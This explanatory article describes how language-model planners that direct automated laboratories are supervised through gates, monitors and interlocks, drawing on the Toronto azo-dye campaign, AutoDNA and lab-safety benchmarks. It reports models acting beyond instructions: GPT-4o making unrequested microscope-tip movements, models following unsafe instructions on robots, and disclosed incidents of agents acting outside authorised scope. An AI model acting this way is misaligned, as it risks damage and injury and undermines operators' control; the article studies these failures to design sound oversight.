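# Supervising language models that direct automated laboratories

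## How a language model comes to direct a laboratory

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, machines run them, and the software uses the results to choose the next ones. Chemists, materials scientists and molecular biologists build such laboratories because they often have to search thousands of combinations of ingredients and conditions to find the answer they want. Since 2023, several groups have used a large language model to choose the experiments. A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to follow instructions and to write plans and code. In this role the model is called the planner, because it sets or revises what the laboratory does next but does not control the motors or heaters itself.

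The work repeats a cycle of four steps: design, make, test and analyse. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example from the University of Toronto. The aim was to find which oxidant best turns a simple compound, p-toluidine, into an azo dye. The design was a plate of 28 wells, with six oxidant systems at four strengths each, plus four controls. People made the plate. An instrument that separates a mixture and weighs its molecules (liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry) tested the wells one at a time, and a language model analysed each result and chose the next well. A series of experiments with a single objective, such as this, is called a campaign.

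Machines took over making and testing first. People kept the step from analysis back to design for longer, because it takes judgement. In the Toronto screen, two oxidant systems used up nearly all the starting material but made far less dye than potassium permanganate. Following a simple rule such as "prefer the well that used up the most starting material" would have led to the wrong chemistry.

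### One request on its way down

Three more layers usually sit between the planner and the physical experiment. Laboratory services are conventional software that manages the instruments, queues, methods and records, and carries out the requests it accepts. Device controllers are the small computers inside the instruments. Interlocks are device-level mechanisms that prevent or end a dangerous state, whatever the planner requests.

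To heat vial 7 to 60 °C for an hour, for example, the planner writes a structured message that names an operation and its arguments. In AutoDNA, a molecular biology laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the available operations are called "atomic services", and each has a description in ordinary language. The models there control a machine for heating samples through just two services, one that sets a temperature and one that starts the reaction (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*).

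A request to read the current temperature would change nothing. The heating request is a state-changing action, one that alters something physical or a record, and so it should have to pass gates. A gate is a check that a request must pass before it reaches the next layer down. Liu and colleagues ran a sequence of gates on their real instrument, and the sequence carries over to a heater without much change:

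1. Software around the planner checks that the arguments make sense, that nobody has pressed the emergency stop, that a person has switched on execution, and that the request lies within the campaign limits. These are the objective, methods, samples, quantities and budget that a person approves before the campaign starts.
2. The laboratory's database service confirms that vial 7 exists in this project and opens a record for the heating.
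3. A service on the instrument's own computer reserves the heater, so that no other session can use it, and checks that the method is on the approved list and that the queue has room.

When a request fails, the planner receives an error message and can try something else. In the Toronto campaign, the planner made 465 tool calls, and the gates refused or deferred 12 requests. The laboratory server stopped nine of these, and the instrument's computer stopped the other three. One of the nine was an attempt to inject a sample before the researcher had enabled execution.

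Once the heating request has gone through, the language model plays no further part in the heating. For an hour, the device controller repeatedly reads a thermometer, compares the reading with 60 °C and adjusts the power. Beneath the controller is an interlock, such as a thermal cut-out that opens the heater's circuit at a fixed temperature even if the controller has crashed or has received 600 instead of 60.

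None of these layers takes chemistry into account. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks control which actions reach the instrument but do not assess whether a proposed experiment is hazardous. The request would pass every check even if vial 7 held something that decomposes at 60 °C.

### Why the model sits at the top

The plainest reason is speed. A language model answers in seconds or minutes. A temperature loop needs a correction every second or faster, and a moving robot arm needs one within milliseconds. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey how engineers have combined language models with physical control systems in general, and they find the model mostly in the role of a slow supervisor over a fast inner loop. They write the arrangement, in slightly simplified form, as

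u(t) = κ(x(t); θ(tₖ)), for tₖ ≤ t < tₖ₊₁.

Here x is the measured state (the vial's temperature), u is the input to the device (the heater's power) and κ is the ordinary control law. The model supplies only the settings θ, at the times tₖ when it is called. The last settings remain in effect between calls, so if a call times out, the heater keeps the vial at 60 °C.

If the planner stops responding and a device keeps its last setting, this is harmless only if that setting is safe for as long as it might last. This is a good reason to include a duration in a heating request, such as "for an hour", so that the device controller can end the heating even if the planner never responds again.

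Du and Chan also consider what happens when the model is wrong, splitting its output into the ideal setting and an error, θ = θ* + δ. If the control law responds smoothly to its settings, the resulting disturbance to the device is at most a constant times the size of δ, so a small error does little harm. They present this as a design template, not a theorem. In a laboratory, some errors can't be treated as small in this way. Asking for 62 °C instead of 60 °C is a small error, but vials 7 and 8 can contain unrelated chemicals. The layered design therefore protects the temperature loop from a slow or erratic planner, but doesn't protect the choice of vial.

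The delay from the model's reasoning matters little when the instrument is slow. When Liu and colleagues replayed their data on a simulated instrument, the model (Claude Opus 5) reasoned for 10 to 24 minutes per campaign of 8 to 24 injections. This is roughly half a minute to three minutes per injection, compared with an assumed 15 minutes for each measurement. An instrument that took ten seconds per measurement would be idle most of the time.

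### The planner and the optimiser

Software chose experiments long before language models did, and much of it still does so by numerical optimisation, usually Bayesian optimisation. The program fits a statistical model to the results so far, estimates how good each untried combination might be and how uncertain that estimate is, and picks the combination with the best mix of promise and uncertainty. This can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed. The review *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* describes a 2021 system that tuned an enzyme assay after testing only 7% of the possible combinations.

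An optimiser chooses only within a search space that people have fixed, such as three temperatures and four solvents, while a planner can also suggest something they didn't list, such as a detergent. When AutoDNA worked on the enzymatic synthesis of DNA, its models first compared two washing buffers from the literature. The yield was still too low, so they added the detergent Tween-20, which nobody had entered as a variable, and raised the concentrations of the enzyme and several reagents. Wu and colleagues report that the yield rose above 98%. The models then tried to shorten the reaction, but stopped when the yield fell.

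For supervision, the difference in how the search space is set matters more than the difference in speed. A chemist can review an optimiser's whole search space once, before the campaign, and exclude the dangerous parts. A planner that builds its search space as it goes may later propose a mixture that nobody had considered at the start. Campaign limits restore part of the protection that a fixed search space gives. The Toronto planner could choose only among approved wells and use one approved method, so it was constrained much like an optimiser, although it could also read a spectrum and notice a failed sample.

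The evidence does not settle whether planners choose better than optimisers. Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, had GPT-4 pick reaction conditions from a published dataset with known yields. With 20 picks, about 5% of the possibilities, it found better conditions than standard Bayesian optimisation did. But they could not tell whether the dataset was in GPT-4's training data, and they warned that the two methods may simply have balanced exploration and exploitation differently. Liu and colleagues compared their planner only with random choice, not with an optimiser on the same plate. The planner reached the best well at about the seventh injection, against an average of 14.5 for a random order.

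In *From Prompts to Protocols*, Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026) add a language model to existing orchestration software. The model both writes protocols and starts and monitors optimisation campaigns. They have tested the system on three simulated laboratories but not yet on a physical one.

### From Coscientist to AutoDNA

The closed loop predates language models. The review *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* traces it to Adam, a "robot scientist" designed in 2004 that had formed and tested its own hypotheses about yeast genes by 2009.

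Language models began directing laboratory equipment with Coscientist, a system that Boiko and colleagues published in 2023. Its central module, a GPT-4 instance called the Planner, had commands to search the web, run Python code, look up documentation and run experiments. When asked to carry out two well-known carbon–carbon coupling reactions, Coscientist looked up the conditions, calculated volumes and wrote code for a pipetting robot with a heating and shaking module. The code called the heater by a method name that did not exist. Coscientist consulted the robot's manual and corrected the name, and the second version ran and made both products. People still carried the plates between machines. A wrong method name is easy to catch because the software fails before heating anything, whereas a valid command for the wrong vial produces no error.

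*Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes ChemCrow, a system in which GPT-4 used 18 chemistry tools to plan and execute the syntheses of an insect repellent and three catalysts. By 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had connected a model to a fully automated cloud laboratory and had it search for cheaper recipes for making protein outside living cells. Their paper, *Using a GPT 5 driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost*, reports a cost per gram 40% lower than the previous best. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in two months, while Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) reports more than 30,000 in six months and adds that the work had not yet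 been peer reviewed. Ginkgo's founders told the station that people must still supply the right questions and constraints.

AutoDNA, which appeared in *Nature* in November 2026, is the best example of current practice. A central planner agent assigns work to other language-model agents that search the literature, manage reagents, design procedures, write instrument code and run the hardware. In its longest demonstration, the laboratory synthesised 78 DNA strands to store digital data, then sequenced them and recovered the data exactly, in about 203.5 hours and 11,382 hardware operations (网易科技, *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature*, 2026). That is about one operation every 64 seconds for eight and a half days, more than any person could approve individually.

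The earlier preprint by Wu and colleagues reports a shorter run, of 162.9 hours and 9,365 steps, in which people only replenished reagents. In the longer run, according to 网易科技, people also cleared away waste at intervals and restocked when the system alerted them. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) reports that, across the *Nature* study as a whole, people built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents, helped with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The system was therefore autonomous in planning and routine execution, but much less so in making repairs and judging evidence.

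AutoDNA also uses language models below the planner, where the Toronto system uses only conventional software. These models write the instrument code and help to schedule and validate it. *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026) describes a conventional execution system beneath them that checks programs, tracks the instruments and allocates resources. Still, one language model checking another is a weaker safeguard than a fixed rule, since both may misread the same manual in the same way.

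AutoDNA's demonstrations involved only nucleic acids, with no cells or animals. Engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the stated set of conditions within which a system may run by itself. A good record inside that domain is weak evidence of what would happen outside it.

### What supervision has to prevent

The request to heat vial 7 can go wrong in three quite different ways.

A language model's instruction to a laboratory can hurt someone or break something. For example, heating a sealed vial of diethyl ether, which boils at about 35 °C, at 60 °C for an hour may burst the vial and release flammable vapour.

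An error in a program can waste material and instrument time, for example by heating an empty vial for an hour. One AutoDNA program left out a reagent transfer and would have heated and measured empty wells if the code-writing agent had not caught the omission. In another case, a program tried to read a sample's fluorescence before the sample was in the instrument. 网易科技 reports that a simulation exposed this mistake before the real run. A digital twin is a simulated copy of a laboratory that is kept up to date with the real one, so that people can test a plan on it first.

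A mistake in an automated laboratory can also produce a false scientific conclusion. If the robot heats vial 8 and the database records vial 7, nothing breaks and no alarm sounds, but the next experiment builds on the error. Two wells on the Toronto plate gave no usable data, probably because the sample had never transferred. A planner that read them as "no product" would have attributed the missing result to the chemistry. Such errors can reach published papers. A 2023 paper reported that the A-Lab in Berkeley had made dozens of new materials by itself, and it later needed a correction after outside researchers raised questions (Scientific American, *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*).

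A safeguard against one of these harms may do nothing about another. For example, a thermal cut-out protects the room but does not help with a mislabelled vial. Deliberate misuse is a further problem because the planner may do exactly what its user asked. Turner argues that misuse calls for a separate assessment of the proposed work before anything runs.

Supervisors have three basic means, and these differ in speed and in how far they depend on the planner.

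In a review, a person judges a plan or a result, which takes minutes at best and often hours. In the Toronto campaign, the longest stretch without a message from the researcher was 8 hours 27 minutes, during which the planner submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. A reviewer thinks independently of the planner but often sees only the information the planner selects, so a persuasive summary can lead the reviewer to approve a bad plan.

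Monitoring means comparing an experiment's state with a rule while the experiment runs. The software that does this, called a runtime monitor, can react within seconds. Some monitors read sensors, and others check camera images with a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. A monitor is independent only if it gets its readings directly from the equipment and the planner cannot edit its rules. A monitor can also err by stopping a safe action, which is called a false intervention.

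An interlock is the fastest of the three, typically acting in a fraction of a second, and it should work without the planner, the network or the laboratory's servers. However, it responds only to simple conditions, such as a temperature, a pressure or whether a door is open. A software emergency stop, like the one in the Toronto system that refuses new submissions until a person releases it, operates one layer higher and works only if that layer's software is still running.

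## Finding out what the planner gets wrong

A laboratory needs a list of the mistakes to catch before it can choose its reviews, monitors and interlocks. There seems to be no public count of accidents in self-driving laboratories from which to build that list, and papers on the subject take their examples from elsewhere. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites US figures for accidental chemical releases of every kind, which caused 227 serious injuries and 57 deaths between April 2020 and July 2024. Its example of an accident, an ethanol pipeline explosion in India in 2023, had conventional causes.

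The lack of published accident reports is weak evidence of safety. The review *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* names toxic emissions, fires and explosions as the main risks in chemistry, and adds that the small quantities in these laboratories limit the scale of most incidents. Researchers may never publish a report of a cracked vial or a small spill. Small quantities are less reassuring in biology, because an escaped organism can multiply.

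Some hazards do not come from the planner. *PREVENT* (Veeramani, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes hazards that mobile robots face when carrying samples between instruments. Spilled chemicals, broken glass or a contaminated glove may lie in the robot's path. The robot may also drop a vial or grip a rack with a misplaced vial. The laser scanners and force sensors that such robots normally carry can miss all of these. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds that a fire near a mobile robot could be more severe because the robot's lithium batteries are flammable.

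These things can happen even when the plan is perfect, so they belong on the list whichever model does the planning. The best evidence about the planner's own mistakes comes from researchers who gave language models laboratory tasks and recorded what went wrong.

### An agent at a real microscope

An atomic force microscope measures the height of a surface by moving a very fine tip across it, mounted on a flexible arm called a cantilever. A careless movement can damage the tip or the sample. In *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) connected language models to one of these microscopes through a system called AILA (Artificially Intelligent Lab Assistant).

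In AILA, a planner passes each task to one of two agents. One searches the microscope's documentation and writes Python code to operate the instrument. The other improves and analyses the images. When code fails, the system returns the error log to the model, which can correct the code up to 20 times.

To test the system, Mandal and colleagues wrote AFMBench, a set of 100 tasks for the physical microscope. Of these, 69 need more than one software tool and 17 need both agents. They ran four models on every task three times and counted a task as a success only if all three attempts worked. GPT-4o had the highest success rate, 65%, and GPT-3.5's was about 33%. GPT-4o failed on 29% of its individual attempts, compared with 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 61% for Llama 3.3.

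All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are out of date. The kinds of failure are more useful to a supervisor today. GPT-4o wrote faulty code in 21.7% of its attempts, which accounts for three quarters of its failures. It seldom chose the wrong agent or tool. It did worse on tasks that combined different skills than on tasks that used one. It succeeded on 88.3% of tasks that needed only the documentation, 33.3% of those that needed only analysis, and 23.3% of those that needed both.

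In another 5.7% of attempts, GPT-4o did not keep to its instructions. When told to change the cantilever, it also made tip movements that could have caused damage. It again did more than asked when told to capture an image and calculate the friction. Other models behaved similarly. Mandal and colleagues call this "sleepwalking" and suggest that the models may be acting from memory instead of following the instruction, but they did not test that explanation.

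Sleepwalking is harder to catch than faulty code because it produces no error message and the final answer is sometimes correct. Someone who checked only the friction value would not know that the tip had moved when it shouldn't have.

The safeguard that Mandal and colleagues added does not cover this case either. They divided the microscope's operations into general and critical ones, and withheld the documentation for the critical ones from AILA. Critical operations, such as laser alignment and factory calibration, are those where a small coding error could seriously damage the instrument. But controlling the tip is a general operation, because almost every experiment requires it. The unrequested movement was therefore an allowed operation at the wrong time, and a gate would have to compare it with the user's request to catch it.

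Correcting code by trial and error is also risky on other instruments. If a script fails halfway through and the agent runs a corrected version from the beginning, the instrument repeats the first half. On a microscope this may waste a few minutes, but a pipetting robot may add the same reagent twice.

AILA did complete some demanding work. It measured friction on graphite at six settings and plotted the results, and it estimated the number of layers in a flake of graphene. These demonstrations show that it can do such experiments, but the repeated trials in AFMBench are better evidence of how often it would fail.

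### Why knowing the science was not enough

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had outperformed other models on earlier sets of questions about materials science, but it did much worse than GPT-4o on the microscope tasks. Its most common error was giving a task to the wrong agent, such as sending an experiment to the agent that analyses images. It made this error in 28.3% of its attempts, compared with 1.3% for GPT-4o.

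A model can correctly answer questions about materials, such as how friction varies with load, and still fail to run the microscope. To run it, the model also has to pick the right tool, write the arguments in the form that the tool accepts, keep track of what has already happened and stop when the task is finished.

Longer tasks also give a model more chances to make mistakes. In its successful attempts, GPT-4o took an average of six steps, and Llama 3.3 took ten. If a model got each step right 95% of the time and never recovered from a mistake, it would finish a six-step task 74% of the time and a ten-step task 60% of the time. At that error rate, a model that seems nearly reliable on single questions would ruin a quarter or more of its experiments.

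To check whether AILA's software had suited GPT-4o better than Claude, Mandal and colleagues connected Claude through a different framework, and the results were consistent with the first ones. They also found that performance depended on how they worded the instructions, with longer and more detailed prompts working more reliably. The study shows that models' ranking on answering questions can reverse when they operate an instrument, but it tested only four models, too few to show how often that happens.

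When a laboratory is choosing a planner, a high score on a chemistry exam is a poor substitute for a trial on the laboratory's own equipment. The trial should use the same prompts and tools as the real campaign, since changing either can change the error rate.

### Questions about laboratory safety

LabSafety Bench is narrower than AFMBench. It uses no lab equipment and tests only whether a model recognises danger when it reads about it. Zhou and colleagues wrote 765 multiple-choice questions, 133 of them with images, and 404 descriptions of laboratory scenes. For each scene, the model has to list the hazards or predict the consequences of a particular action.

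LabSafety Bench tested 19 models. GPT-4o did best on the text-only multiple-choice questions, with 86.55%. Open questions about hazards were harder, and no model reached 70% overall. The average score was about 70% for the most common hazards but only 53% for ways someone might carry out the procedure improperly. The lower score matters more for a planner, because its job is to specify the procedure.

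The models most often got multiple-choice questions wrong because they misjudged priorities. They also made up chemistry. When asked which pair of substances is most likely to be more toxic together than their separate effects would suggest, GPT-4o chose benzene and carbon tetrachloride, reasoning that both harm the liver. The correct answer was alcohol and chlorinated solvents. An explanation like GPT-4o's could easily persuade a hurried reviewer.

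The scoring method can change how models rank. GPT-4o-mini came first on hazard identification with 67.85%, ahead of the larger GPT-4o, but it had written longer lists, which are more likely to include the expected hazards. When Zhou and colleagues made every model name exactly three, five or ten hazards, GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o-mini. A long list of warnings is therefore not good evidence that a planner has understood the experiment.

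Zhou and colleagues also tried some common remedies. Additional training on safety material helped the smaller models substantially. Having models look up reference documents before answering often made their answers worse. Connecting a model to ChemCrow's chemistry tools gave inconsistent gains. A laboratory that gives its planner a safety manual should therefore test whether the manual improves its decisions.

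These scores also come from older models. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent ones, using pictures from a robot's cameras instead of written descriptions. The cameras, on the robot's head, torso and wrists, photographed a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. The benchmark's 164 tasks range from picking up a single object to procedures with many stages. Some are dangerous enough that the model should stop and call a person, or refuse.

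Each model takes a multiple-choice test and also describes in its own words what is unsafe in the scene, what harm might result and what the robot should do. Sun and colleagues combine the marks for the written answers into a safety score. They also record how often a model rates a high-risk task as less dangerous than it is.

| | Multiple choice | Safety score for written answers | High-risk tasks underestimated |
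|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 92.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6% | 22.9% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 74.9% | 48.6% | 34.3% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 41.7% | 28.6% |

GPT-5.2 wrote clearly better answers than GPT-4o but underestimated the risk of high-risk tasks slightly more often. The gap was four percentage points on at most 164 tasks, so it may be due to chance. Still, GPT-5.2 showed no sign of improvement on this error, which matters most for deciding when to call a person.

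Part of the problem was that the models focused mostly on opaque, high-contrast objects and neglected transparent glassware. They recognised glassware and hazard symbols better in sharper images, and the wrist cameras helped them judge details near the robot's hands. Safety performance fell substantially when Sun and colleagues removed the explicit safety rules from the prompt.

GPT-4o judged part of the written answers, and Sun and colleagues conclude that it was too generous and missed subtle violations. It gave GPT-5.2's plans 86.6% for feasibility under the safety rules, but only 50.0% of those plans matched the experts' plans. For the human participants, the two numbers were 88.4% and 85.4%. The 50.0% may understate how many of GPT-5.2's plans were safe, because a plan can differ from the expert's and still be safe. A laboratory that uses one language model to approve another's plans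 could also miss subtle violations.

*LabOPBench* (2026) covers models from this year and gives two percentages for each model in each category. On 21 questions about experimental safety, GPT-5.5 had the highest scores, 42.9% and 50.8%, while Claude Opus 4.7 had 33.3% and 40.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 44.8% and 47.9% on 16 questions about monitoring an experiment, but more than 85% on both measures for questions about experiment notes.

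With so few questions, a ten-point difference between two models means little. The low scores overall are more informative, since none of the eight models got much more than half of the safety questions right. But the Toronto group has already run its campaign replays with Claude Opus 5, which is newer than any Claude model in these tests, and a laboratory should expect to repeat such measurements each time it changes its model.

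### What a question cannot test

In LabSafety Bench and LABSHIELD, the test ends when the model answers, so the model never has to deal with later events. These tests can show whether it knows that a sealed vial of ether should not go on a heater, but not whether it would write the correct vial number an hour into a campaign or what it would do if the heater stopped responding.

Such tests also can't detect sleepwalking, because a written plan may contain exactly the right steps while the code that carries it out contains an extra one. Mandal and colleagues had to compare the microscope's actions with the instruction to find it.

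A low score can also mislead, by making a planner look less safe than it is. The models in LABSHIELD had to recognise hazards in camera images, but many planners never see an image of the bench and work only from the laboratory's database. Errors in that database matter far more to such a planner than failing to spot a glass beaker in a photograph. A planner that is allowed to choose only among approved wells also has few chances to act on a poor grasp of chemistry.

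Testing a model with questions takes little effort and can safely cover explosions, toxic gases and other situations nobody would create on purpose. It can help a laboratory rule out a model that does not recognise obvious dangers. Trials on hardware are slow and can only include mistakes that the laboratory can tolerate, but they are needed to find errors in code, timing and the order of steps.

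### From a failure to the layer that can catch it

A laboratory can begin its own list with a single task. It writes down every request the planner will make and how each one could be wrong but still look valid to the software. It then runs the task many times with water or another harmless substitute and adds any other errors it finds. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* recommends that laboratories report the error rate for each step, the variation within and between runs, and each type of failure and whether the system recovered, most of which an overall success rate would hide.

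The gates' logs are another good source, because a refused request can show where the planner was wrong about the state of the laboratory.

A planner might ask a pipetting robot to move 200 microlitres of a reagent from a stock bottle into vial 7, heat the vial at 60 °C for 60 minutes, and measure the product. The vial holds 2 millilitres. The table below lists six ways this can fail. Mandal and colleagues observed unrequested steps on a real instrument, and they also found faulty arguments in the models' code, which are similar to a wrong unit. The safety questions show that models can misjudge which chemicals are dangerous together. The Toronto plate, where two samples probably never transferred, shows how a planner could misread a result. The stale record and the repeated command come from reasoning about how the layers exchange messages, and none of these benchmarks measures how often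 they occur.

It is usually best to catch a failure in the earliest layer with the information to detect it, because there is less to undo. That layer is sometimes far from the planner. Software that checks the planner's arguments can reject a volume of 200 millilitres as too large for the vial, but it can't detect that a colleague has swapped two bottles.

Some versions of each failure will get past the first check. Heating times of 60 seconds and 60 minutes are both within the heater's normal range, so if the planner writes seconds instead of minutes, only a comparison with the approved plan will show the mistake. A check for repeated commands works only if the planner's software reuses the same identifier when it resends a request. With a new identifier, a repeated transfer looks like a new one. A check for incompatible reagents must account for everything already in the vial, including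 what earlier steps added, because the new reagent may be harmless by itself.

| Failure in the task | Earliest layer that could catch it | Information that layer needs |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong unit:** the planner requests 200 millilitres instead of 200 microlitres | The software around the planner, when it checks the arguments | The required unit for each argument, the capacity of the vial and the approved volume |
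| **Incompatible reagents:** the new reagent reacts dangerously with the contents of vial 7 | A person's review of the campaign limits; for mixtures that the planner proposes later, a chemical check before the request reaches laboratory services | The identity, amount and concentration of everything in the vial, the planned temperature, and rules on which substances must not meet |
| **Stale inventory record:** the database lists a bottle that someone has since replaced | Laboratory services, just before the transfer | A fresh barcode scan to identify the bottle, a weight or liquid-level reading to confirm the amount, and the time of the last check |
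| **Repeated command:** the reply to the first transfer request gets lost, so the planner sends it again | Laboratory services, before they pass the second request to the robot | One identifier that stays the same for every attempt at this transfer, and the robot's record of whether the first attempt ran |
| **Unrequested step:** the planner adds a second heating period that nobody asked for | The software around the planner, before it forwards the request | The approved steps in order, in a form that software can compare with each request, and a record of the steps already completed |
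| **Misread result:** the planner concludes that the reaction failed, although the reagent never reached the vial | Analysis software in laboratory services, before the planner chooses the next experiment | The raw measurement, the results of control samples, and a weight or liquid-level reading from after the transfer |

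## Deciding what the planner may do

A check that spots a wrong unit or a repeated transfer is useful only if it can also refuse the request, so the laboratory has to settle which software has final authority. *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly* (Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes conversational authority, which covers working out what a person wants, asking questions and proposing actions, from execution authority, which determines what runs. A planner can have full conversational authority and no execution authority. It may then propose any state-changing action, but laboratory services decide whether to carry it out.

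### Limits on what a planner can request

If the planner could send arbitrary code to the heater, someone would have to read the code to find out what it would do to vial 7. A typed request, such as the structured message to hold the vial at 60 °C for an hour, is much easier to judge. It can name only an operation from a fixed list, and each argument must have a set form. Software checks the request against a schema, a machine-readable description of the arguments and their permitted values, and rejects any that does not match.

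A request can match the schema and still be a bad idea, so many instruments also need a list of approved methods. A method is a complete set of instrument settings that people have tested, such as the solvents, flow rate and detector wavelengths for a chromatography run. The planner chooses a method by name and cannot change the settings inside it. This reduces flexibility somewhat, because if an experiment requires a slower run than the approved methods allow, a person must add a new method.

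Scoped permissions connect each request to a person and a project. The planner acts under the account of the researcher it works for, so it can reach only the samples and instruments open to that researcher. A laboratory can grant permission to read more broadly than permission to make changes. For example, a planner that can see the status of every instrument but submit jobs to only one can plan around a busy laboratory without disturbing anyone's work.

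Other people use the instruments too, so a session reserves an instrument with a claim, which keeps other sessions off it. The session sends a regular signal, called a heartbeat, to show that it is still running. If the heartbeat stops, the claim lapses, so a crashed program cannot block the instrument all night. Accepted jobs wait in a queue with a maximum length, which stops a planner caught in a loop from filling the instrument's schedule for a week.

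Each of a hundred injections may be acceptable, but together they may use up the sample. A budget prevents this by capping the total, which the other limits do not do. It should count failed attempts, since these also consume material.

### Why the prompt is not enough

Writing "never make more than 20 injections" into the planner's prompt would be quicker, and such rules make bad requests less likely. In the LABSHIELD tests, for example, the models' safety performance fell substantially without explicit safety rules. But a prompt can't block a bad request that the planner sends anyway. GPT-4o moved the microscope's tip when it had been told only to change the cantilever.

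*Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a laboratory's safeguards must not rely on the model to refuse unsafe instructions. It cites tests on real robots in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other models followed such instructions. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed incidents in which their agents acted outside their authorised scope, which is another reason to enforce limits outside the model.

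Even a planner that always obeyed its prompt would lack some information it needs, because the prompt cannot show that a colleague took over the instrument a minute ago or that a second planner has just queued the same sample. Laboratory services can detect both because they receive every user's requests. They also stay the same when the laboratory switches to a new model, which may respond differently to the old prompt.

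Explaining the limits in the prompt is still useful, because the planner then makes fewer requests that will be refused. In the Toronto system, the planner is also instructed to treat a refusal as information and correct its request.

### How the Toronto system divides authority

Liu and colleagues built a system in Toronto that applies most of these limits to a real instrument. It has three layers. The top layer is a project room, a shared workspace where the researcher and the planner exchange messages and can see the plate, the budget and the state of the instrument. The middle layer is the planner, with tools for reading data, analysing spectra and requesting measurements. The bottom layer consists of laboratory services. Only one service on the laboratory server can reach the instrument's computer, so the planner has to go through it.

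A researcher first describes the campaign's purpose. The planner then drafts the campaign limits, including the measure of success and the injection volume. Software checks the method against the instrument's requirements, and the draft appears in the project room as a card with buttons to approve or deny it. Approval covers the whole campaign, so the researcher need not approve each injection. A separate switch allows the planner to execute requests, and the researcher can turn it off at any time.

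Each submission then passes through the same sequence of gates as the request to heat vial 7. The database service creates a record before the job enters the queue, so even failed jobs are recorded. After the last gate, the software immediately checks the instrument's status in case the run has failed to start.

When a measurement finishes, a background program copies the result into the project room and wakes the planner. The planner reads the campaign's state from the saved records instead of relying on its earlier conversation. The campaign can therefore continue after a restart, and the injection count does not depend on the planner's memory.

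The planner cannot approve its own campaign, run an unregistered sample, delete records or alter the log of its tool calls.

### What the gates stopped

The campaign used 20 injections. Sixteen were first measurements of wells on the 28-well plate, and the other four were further attempts at wells that the planner selected for checking. Another 12 injections were made outside the campaign and did not count towards its limit. Eleven were single injections that the planner submitted before the researcher approved the campaign, and one was a solvent blank. A campaign limit of this kind therefore does not cap the total use of an instrument or a sample unless the laboratory counts single injections as well.

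The gates refused or deferred 12 of the planner's 465 tool calls:

| Reason | Requests | What the check prevented | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher had not enabled execution | 1 | An injection without permission | Software around the planner |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | A second set of limits for the same experiment | Software around the planner |
| The planner repeated an identical call | 3 | A runaway loop of submissions | Software around the planner |
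| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Spending the budget twice on one well | Software around the planner |
| Another session held the instrument | 2 | Two sessions competing for the instrument | Instrument's computer |
| The queue was full | 1 | More than 20 waiting runs | Instrument's computer |

Eight of the 12 were duplicates of some kind, which suggests that the planner's usual mistake was losing track of what it had already done. It generally responded well to refusals. For example, when it was refused an injection because the researcher had not yet enabled execution, it posted the request in the project room for the researcher to review.

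The planner made 465 calls, of which 12 were refused. Ten of the refusals were for attempts to submit a well, against 31 successful submissions, or roughly one refusal for every three injections that went ahead. The overall refusal rate is much lower because it includes calls to read or analyse data, most of which had little chance of breaking a limit.

None of the planner's requests named an unapproved method or exceeded the budget, so the campaign does not show how well the gates would have enforced these two limits.

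All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes, so the gates had little or nothing to stop during the 8 hours and 27 minutes when the researcher sent no messages. This is encouraging about the planner's behaviour, but it would have been a much harder test of the gates if the planner had started making mistakes during those hours. One more refusal came after the log behind the table ended, when the planner resubmitted a failed well and the instrument's computer rejected it because someone was operating the instrument directly.

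### Whether the planner read the results correctly

The planner flagged the two wells without usable data as possible failed transfers, and organic chemists agreed with its failure assignments. It also identified the dye from its molecular mass and several other kinds of evidence. Three chemists judged the evidence consistent with the dye, and the group confirmed the identification with a reference sample it made separately.

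Potassium permanganate at the highest strength worked best, giving about 30% of the theoretical yield. By the planner's measurements, the best wells of the next three oxidant systems contained 6.8% to 8.2% as much dye as that well. A separate analysis in the instrument maker's software gave 7.4% to 8.2%. The measurement uncertainty, about 13% of each value, was too large to rank those three systems against one another. The remaining two produced about 1% or less.

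Each condition had only one well, so a pipetting error could have changed that condition's place in the ranking. The chemists' checks and the separate analysis show that the planner read the data correctly, but not that a second plate would give the same result.

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the planner to measure every well, so the planner could choose only the order of measurements and which wells to repeat. To see how it would choose with fewer injections, Liu and colleagues replaced the instrument with a simulator that returned the stored result for each well the planner picked. They ran 23 simulated campaigns with budgets from 1 to 28 injections.

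None of the six campaigns with one or two injections found the best well. Two of the three with four injections did, and so did all 14 with eight or more. Picking wells at random would find the best well 14% of the time with four injections and 29% with eight. With 12 or more injections, every campaign also recovered the full ranking of the six oxidant systems, and no campaign named a well as the best without having measured it.

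Each budget was tested in at most three campaigns. A planner with a 37% success rate would succeed three times in a row about 5% of the time, so three successes at one budget are weak evidence of a high success rate. All the campaigns also used the same plate and the same model.

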